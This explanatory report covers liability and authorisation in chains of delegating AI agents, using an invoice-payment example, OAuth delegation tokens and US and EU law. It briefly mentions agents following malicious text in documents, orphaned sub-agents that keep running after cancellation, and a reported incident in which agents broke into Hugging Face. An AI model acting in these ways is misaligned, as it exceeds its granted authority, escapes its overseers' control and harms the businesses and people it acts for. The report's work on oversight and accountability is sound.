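A person can't reasonably audit the fifth agent in a chain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose setting points in the contracts called liability firebreaks. At each one, an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against its sub-agents' failures, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

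Suppose C gets 1% of conversions wrong. If an error costs $400, the expected loss is $4, and B's supplier might accept that risk for a fee of $5. If an error costs $40,000, the expected loss is $400, so B would probably stop and ask. The firm could then authorise the conversion at its own risk or have a person do it.

A firebreak makes clear which company the firm should claim from, but it doesn't guarantee that that company can pay. If B's supplier has accepted liability for 10,000 conversions and C makes the same $400 mistake on all of them, the supplier owes $4 million.

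Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes dividing responsibility instead according to how much authority each agent passes on. If the orchestrator passes 90% of its authority over a payment to B, and B passes half of that to C, then B and C are each 45% responsible. Their shares add up to 90%, although Sun states that the sub-agents' shares always add up to 100%. That is true only if the orchestrator passes on all of its authority. The obvious correction is to leave the other 10% with the orchestrator, which would divide a $400 loss into $180 for B, $180 for C and $40 for the orchestrator.

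Even with that correction, the formula is a poor way to divide the cost because it doesn't account for who made the mistake. B would bear $180 even if it had followed all its instructions. The formula also requires authority to be expressed as a percentage, but authority usually consists of separate permissions, such as reading an address or making a payment. The April 2026 version of the paper describes planned experiments but has no results.

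### Recording who authorised each agent

Firebreaks and shared liability both require a reliable record of who authorised each agent. An agent that simply uses a person's login leaves a poor record. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that kept users' logins in browser cookies. This made it hard for users to limit or withdraw the agent's access, or to check afterwards what it had done.

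One proposal uses three signed digital passes, called tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, states what the user allows the agent to do. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give an app access to a calendar without sharing a password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of the person's identity.

When one agent calls another, it can trade its token for a new one through a procedure called OAuth token exchange. The new token still names the original user as the subject. It names the agent now acting as the actor, and it can list earlier agents in nested layers behind it. On the invoice chain, the tokens might contain the following:

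| Token holder | Subject | Actors, latest first | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Accounts manager | Orchestrator | Read all invoices and pay up to $5,000 each |
| B | Accounts manager | B, orchestrator | Read today's invoices, orders and delivery records |
| C | Accounts manager | C, B, orchestrator | Read three fields on one invoice |

Permissions should only shrink as they pass down the chain. B can't pay anyone, so it can't give C permission to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that let each holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. B could add "this invoice only" and "expires in five minutes" before passing the token to C. With ordinary token exchange, the server that issues each new token has to ensure that permissions don't grow.

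South and colleagues recommend stating the main permissions as fixed rules, because an agent may misread instructions in plain language or follow malicious text in a document. The accounts manager could write "let the agent pay approved suppliers, but never change their bank details", and a language model would translate this into rules for the payment system. Because the translation may be wrong, the manager would check the rules before they took effect. Critics object that the scheme could give large identity providers more power and more data about users.

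#### Gaps in the standards

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing standard treats the earlier agents listed in a token as "informational only". The standard doesn't define how a server should verify the list or preserve it over several exchanges. C's token might therefore name B but leave out the orchestrator, and another company's server might have no way to detect the omission.

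The June 2026 version by Prasad and colleagues describes six ways to keep the list, which differ in how much of the chain each participant reveals. The difference matters if B's supplier wants to prove that it had authority without naming its subcontractor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent agents that act for users across several organisations. These proposals are drafts, and the IETF (2026), which publishes internet standards, allows people to cite them only as work in progress.

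#### Withdrawing permission

The firm also has to be able to cancel an agent's authority during a task. If the payment system checks a token only when a session starts, a cancelled agent may keep paying until the token expires. At one payment a second, a token that stays valid for five more minutes allows 300 more payments, which would cost $120,000 if all of them were wrong.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu recommend checking authority when an action takes place and refusing the action if the check can't be completed. The report is an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on digital identity. Even with a check before every payment, the firm may cancel the authority just as a payment goes through. Bucci and Lu suggest deciding beforehand whether such payments should finish.

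Cancelling the orchestrator's token is also not enough if B and C keep running. Reid and colleagues call agents that continue after their supervisor has stopped "orphaned instances", and warn that a cancellation has to interrupt agents already at work. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling every token in the chain at once when an agent's behaviour looks suspicious.

### What the record proves

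Suppose the firm has complete records for the Toronto invoice. They show that C acted for the accounts manager, through B and the orchestrator, that C had permission to read the invoice, and that the orchestrator had permission to pay up to $5,000. If the signatures are secure, no supplier can plausibly deny its agent's part. The firm still overpaid by US$400 because C, which had permission to convert the amount, converted it wrongly.

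Bucci and Lu distinguish authority from accuracy because an agent can stay within its permission and still do the task badly, or make an accurate payment that exceeds the firm's limit.

A valid permission doesn't show that the work served the user's purpose either. The accounts manager wants the firm to pay each bill once, in the amount owed. A token that allows payments of up to $5,000 per invoice enforces neither condition, so two agents can pay the same bill and the records will show that both payments were authorized. The firm can turn some of these conditions into rules, for example by allowing one payment per invoice number. But a rule to pay only the right amount works only if someone knows what that amount is.

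The record is more useful for separating advice from action. Bucci and Lu note that an agent exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something. C and B produce figures and recommendations, while the orchestrator makes the payment. If only the payment step has permission to pay, the firm knows to put its final review at that step.

### Why developers may split work too finely

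Each hand-off between agents can lose information, add auditing work and make responsibility less clear. If a developer pays only part of the resulting costs, it has an incentive to use too many agents. *The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, 2026) models this problem as a game in which a regulator first sets the share of these costs that developers must bear, and developers then choose where to divide a workflow between agents.

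In an invented example, the first hand-off saves a developer $10 per task, the second $6, the third $3 and the fourth 50 cents. Each one also costs $4 in lost context and extra auditing. A developer who bears the full $4 stops after two hand-offs. A developer who bears only a quarter of it, or $1, adds a third hand-off. That hand-off saves $3 but costs $4 in total, so everyone together is $1 worse off.

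Hoshino proves that in the model, developers always delegate more deeply than is best for society unless they bear the full cost. But full liability may not be the best policy, because tracing losses and enforcing claims also costs money. In the example, full liability would save $1 per task, so it isn't worthwhile if enforcement costs $2. The regulator should raise the developers' share only as long as each increase saves more than it adds in enforcement costs.

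With the best share, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost. Halving that cost would therefore cut the loss by three-quarters, which is a good argument for investing in traces and signed records. These results are mathematical and don't measure how much over-delegation happens in practice.

The model also gives a reason for concern about Tomašev and colleagues' first step, splitting a task until each part can be checked. This creates more hand-offs, whose costs may fall on someone other than the developer. An extra hand-off is still worthwhile if it lets a $1 automated check replace a $20 review and adds less than $19 in other costs.

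### American law

Under the American rule described earlier, an agent that appoints a subagent answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct. That rule resembles Tomašev and colleagues' chain, but the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act under the principal's control. The commentary in its *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an orchestrator can't appoint B in the legal sense.

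If the firm runs all three agents itself, their actions will generally count as the firm's own. The rule on subagents could apply if the firm appoints a bookkeeping company as its agent and that company appoints another company to handle conversions. If B's supplier only sells a service, it may not be the firm's agent, and the contract will largely determine what the supplier owes.

A Canadian case is consistent with this view of software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's service and held the airline responsible. South and colleagues take the case to suggest that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. That seems right, but the case is limited evidence because the tribunal handles small claims, and the chatbot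 gave information and didn't carry out a task through other agents.

#### When an agent exceeds its authority

A firm may have to honour a promise it never authorised. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if its conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Suppose the orchestrator usually negotiates with suppliers and promises one of them a $400 rush fee, although internal rules forbid it. A court that applied the doctrine to software might make the firm pay.

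South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need for this doctrine. A supplier that can look up the orchestrator's limits doesn't have to rely on appearances. The supplier would also find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the orchestrator had a permission the token didn't contain.

#### Careless selection and supervision

The firm may also be liable for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that a person who picks an unsuitable AI agent could face a claim for negligent selection. If that agent then picks other agents, the claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision. A firm that let its orchestrator choose whichever converter claimed the highest accuracy would have a weak defence, though records of each converter's past performance would strengthen it.

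#### Agreed procedures for catching errors

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, covers some errors in electronic transactions. Suppose a firm and its supplier agree that both will confirm the currency of every electronic order. If the firm does so but the supplier doesn't, and the supplier misses an error that the check would have caught, the firm may be able to avoid the consequences of the error. Agreeing on a check therefore has legal as well as practical value, at least between companies that deal with each other directly.

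### European law

#### The AI Act

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. Providers must, for example, design any system that interacts with people so that they know it is AI. This would apply to an orchestrator that emails a supplier's staff.

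The strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the systems to record events and allow human oversight. They must also have written agreements with component suppliers that cover the information and technical access the providers need. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

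These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list, so most of these duties would probably never apply to the firm's agents. The Act relies on regulators and fines, and doesn't itself give the firm a right to recover its $400.

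#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does provide compensation. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers only products that first reach the EU market or enter use after 9 December 2026. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) extends no-fault liability to software, including software built into other products. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

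Suppose a patient uses an agent that orders medicines, and the agent relies on another company's component to convert doses. If a defect in the component causes an overdose, the patient can claim compensation from the company that sold the agent. The component's maker may be liable too, and the patient doesn't have to work out how the two companies should divide the compensation. A court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

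The directive does not help the firm in the invoice example, because it covers harm to natural persons and the firm is a company that has lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It adds that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. For an overpayment, the contract therefore matters more than the new directive.

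#### The withdrawn liability directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along a chain of companies.

The Parliament debated the issue in October 2026. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialists and Greens called for new rules making AI companies liable for harm from their models, as manufacturers are for other products. The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough and that Europe needed less regulation. The Act doesn't fill this gap, because a regulator's fine doesn't compensate the customer. But a new law would still have to specify whether the model's developer,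 the agent's seller or the company using the agent should pay.

The debate followed an incident over the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc also reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents. These investigations may clarify what regulators expect of AI developers, but they don't concern ordinary business losses.

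### Software can't pay

Tomašev and colleagues write that A holds B liable, but B is software, so it has no money of its own and can't go to prison. Reid and colleagues note that the usual deterrents, dismissal and liability, don't apply to agents. A firm can shut B down and start an identical copy a second later. Training can change how an agent behaves, but it doesn't compensate the firm for its losses.

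Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that these may work poorly for AI agents, which make decisions that people can't easily interpret and act at great speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability for them.

The objection is correct, and it limits what agents can agree among themselves. "B accepts liability" has to mean that a person or company accepts it, or that someone has set money aside for it. Every agent in a chain therefore needs a link to such a party, because a firebreak at an agent with no identifiable owner protects nobody.

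#### The reviewer who takes the blame

An employee can be made answerable for every decision by having to approve it, but may have little real control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

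Suppose the firm asks a clerk to approve 400 matches a day. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so reviewing all of them would take 133 hours. In an eight-hour day the clerk has 72 seconds per match, which may be enough to compare two totals but not to investigate a doubt about the currency. If the clerk approves the Toronto invoice, the record will show a human decision, although the workload set by the firm made a careful decision impossible.

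Asking for more approvals can make this worse by lengthening the queue. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine work through and demanding more effort from the reviewer, such as a written reason, only when the case is uncertain or unusual. They also suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do, because a clerk who never matches invoices will gradually lose the ability to spot a bad match.

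A firm can check whether a reviewer has real control by asking whether the person has enough time, sees the evidence and can refuse without a penalty. The clerk can properly review at most 24 cases a day. If the threshold sends more than that to review, the firm needs more reviewers, or it should accept the remaining cases as its own risk and not put the clerk's name on them.

#### Insurance, bonds and assigned duties

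An insurer can pay even if the responsible supplier can't. The premium has to cover the expected loss, which is $8 for a match with a 0.98 probability of being right and $72 for one at 0.82. Insurance might make sense for the first match, but a $20 review is much cheaper for the second. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but if hundreds of firms use the same model and it misreads the same type of invoice, they will all file claims at about the same time.

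Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, a supplier can also deposit a bond before work starts. The supplier gets the money back unless the customer challenges the result within a set period and deposits a matching amount. If they can't resolve the dispute automatically, a panel of people or AI agents decides it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, similarly propose tying an agent's time-limited authority to a human owner and pledging collateral in advance. They argue that settling disputes afterwards is too slow when one bad transaction can empty an account.

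A bond can deter carelessness even if it is smaller than the loss. Suppose B's supplier saves $1 per invoice by skipping a check that would prevent wrong payments on 5% of invoices. If the firm discovers a quarter of those errors before the supplier gets its bond back, the supplier loses the bond on 1.25% of invoices. Any bond above $80 then makes the check worthwhile for the supplier, although the firm needs $400 to cover its loss. If the firm discovers only one error in 50, the bond has to exceed $1,000. Bonds are weakest against errors that are hard to notice, like the Toronto overpayment, because the firm may not discover them until after the supplier has its money back.

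Assigning duties in advance costs less and can be combined with both. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to attach accountability to roles before anything goes wrong, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards. The finance director could answer for payment limits, the accounts manager for thresholds and reviewers' workload, and C's supplier for confirming currencies. The guidance also recommends giving every agent its own identity and a named owner, and lists Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) among its sources of good practice. The guidance isn't law, but a firm that ignores it may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

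Inside a firm, a duty can determine who has to fix the process. To recover money from another company, the firm needs the same duty in a contract and a damages limit high enough to cover the loss. If C's contract requires C to confirm the currency against the supplier's address, the firm or B's supplier has a clear claim for the Toronto error. If nobody's contract mentions currency, the firm will probably lose the $400.
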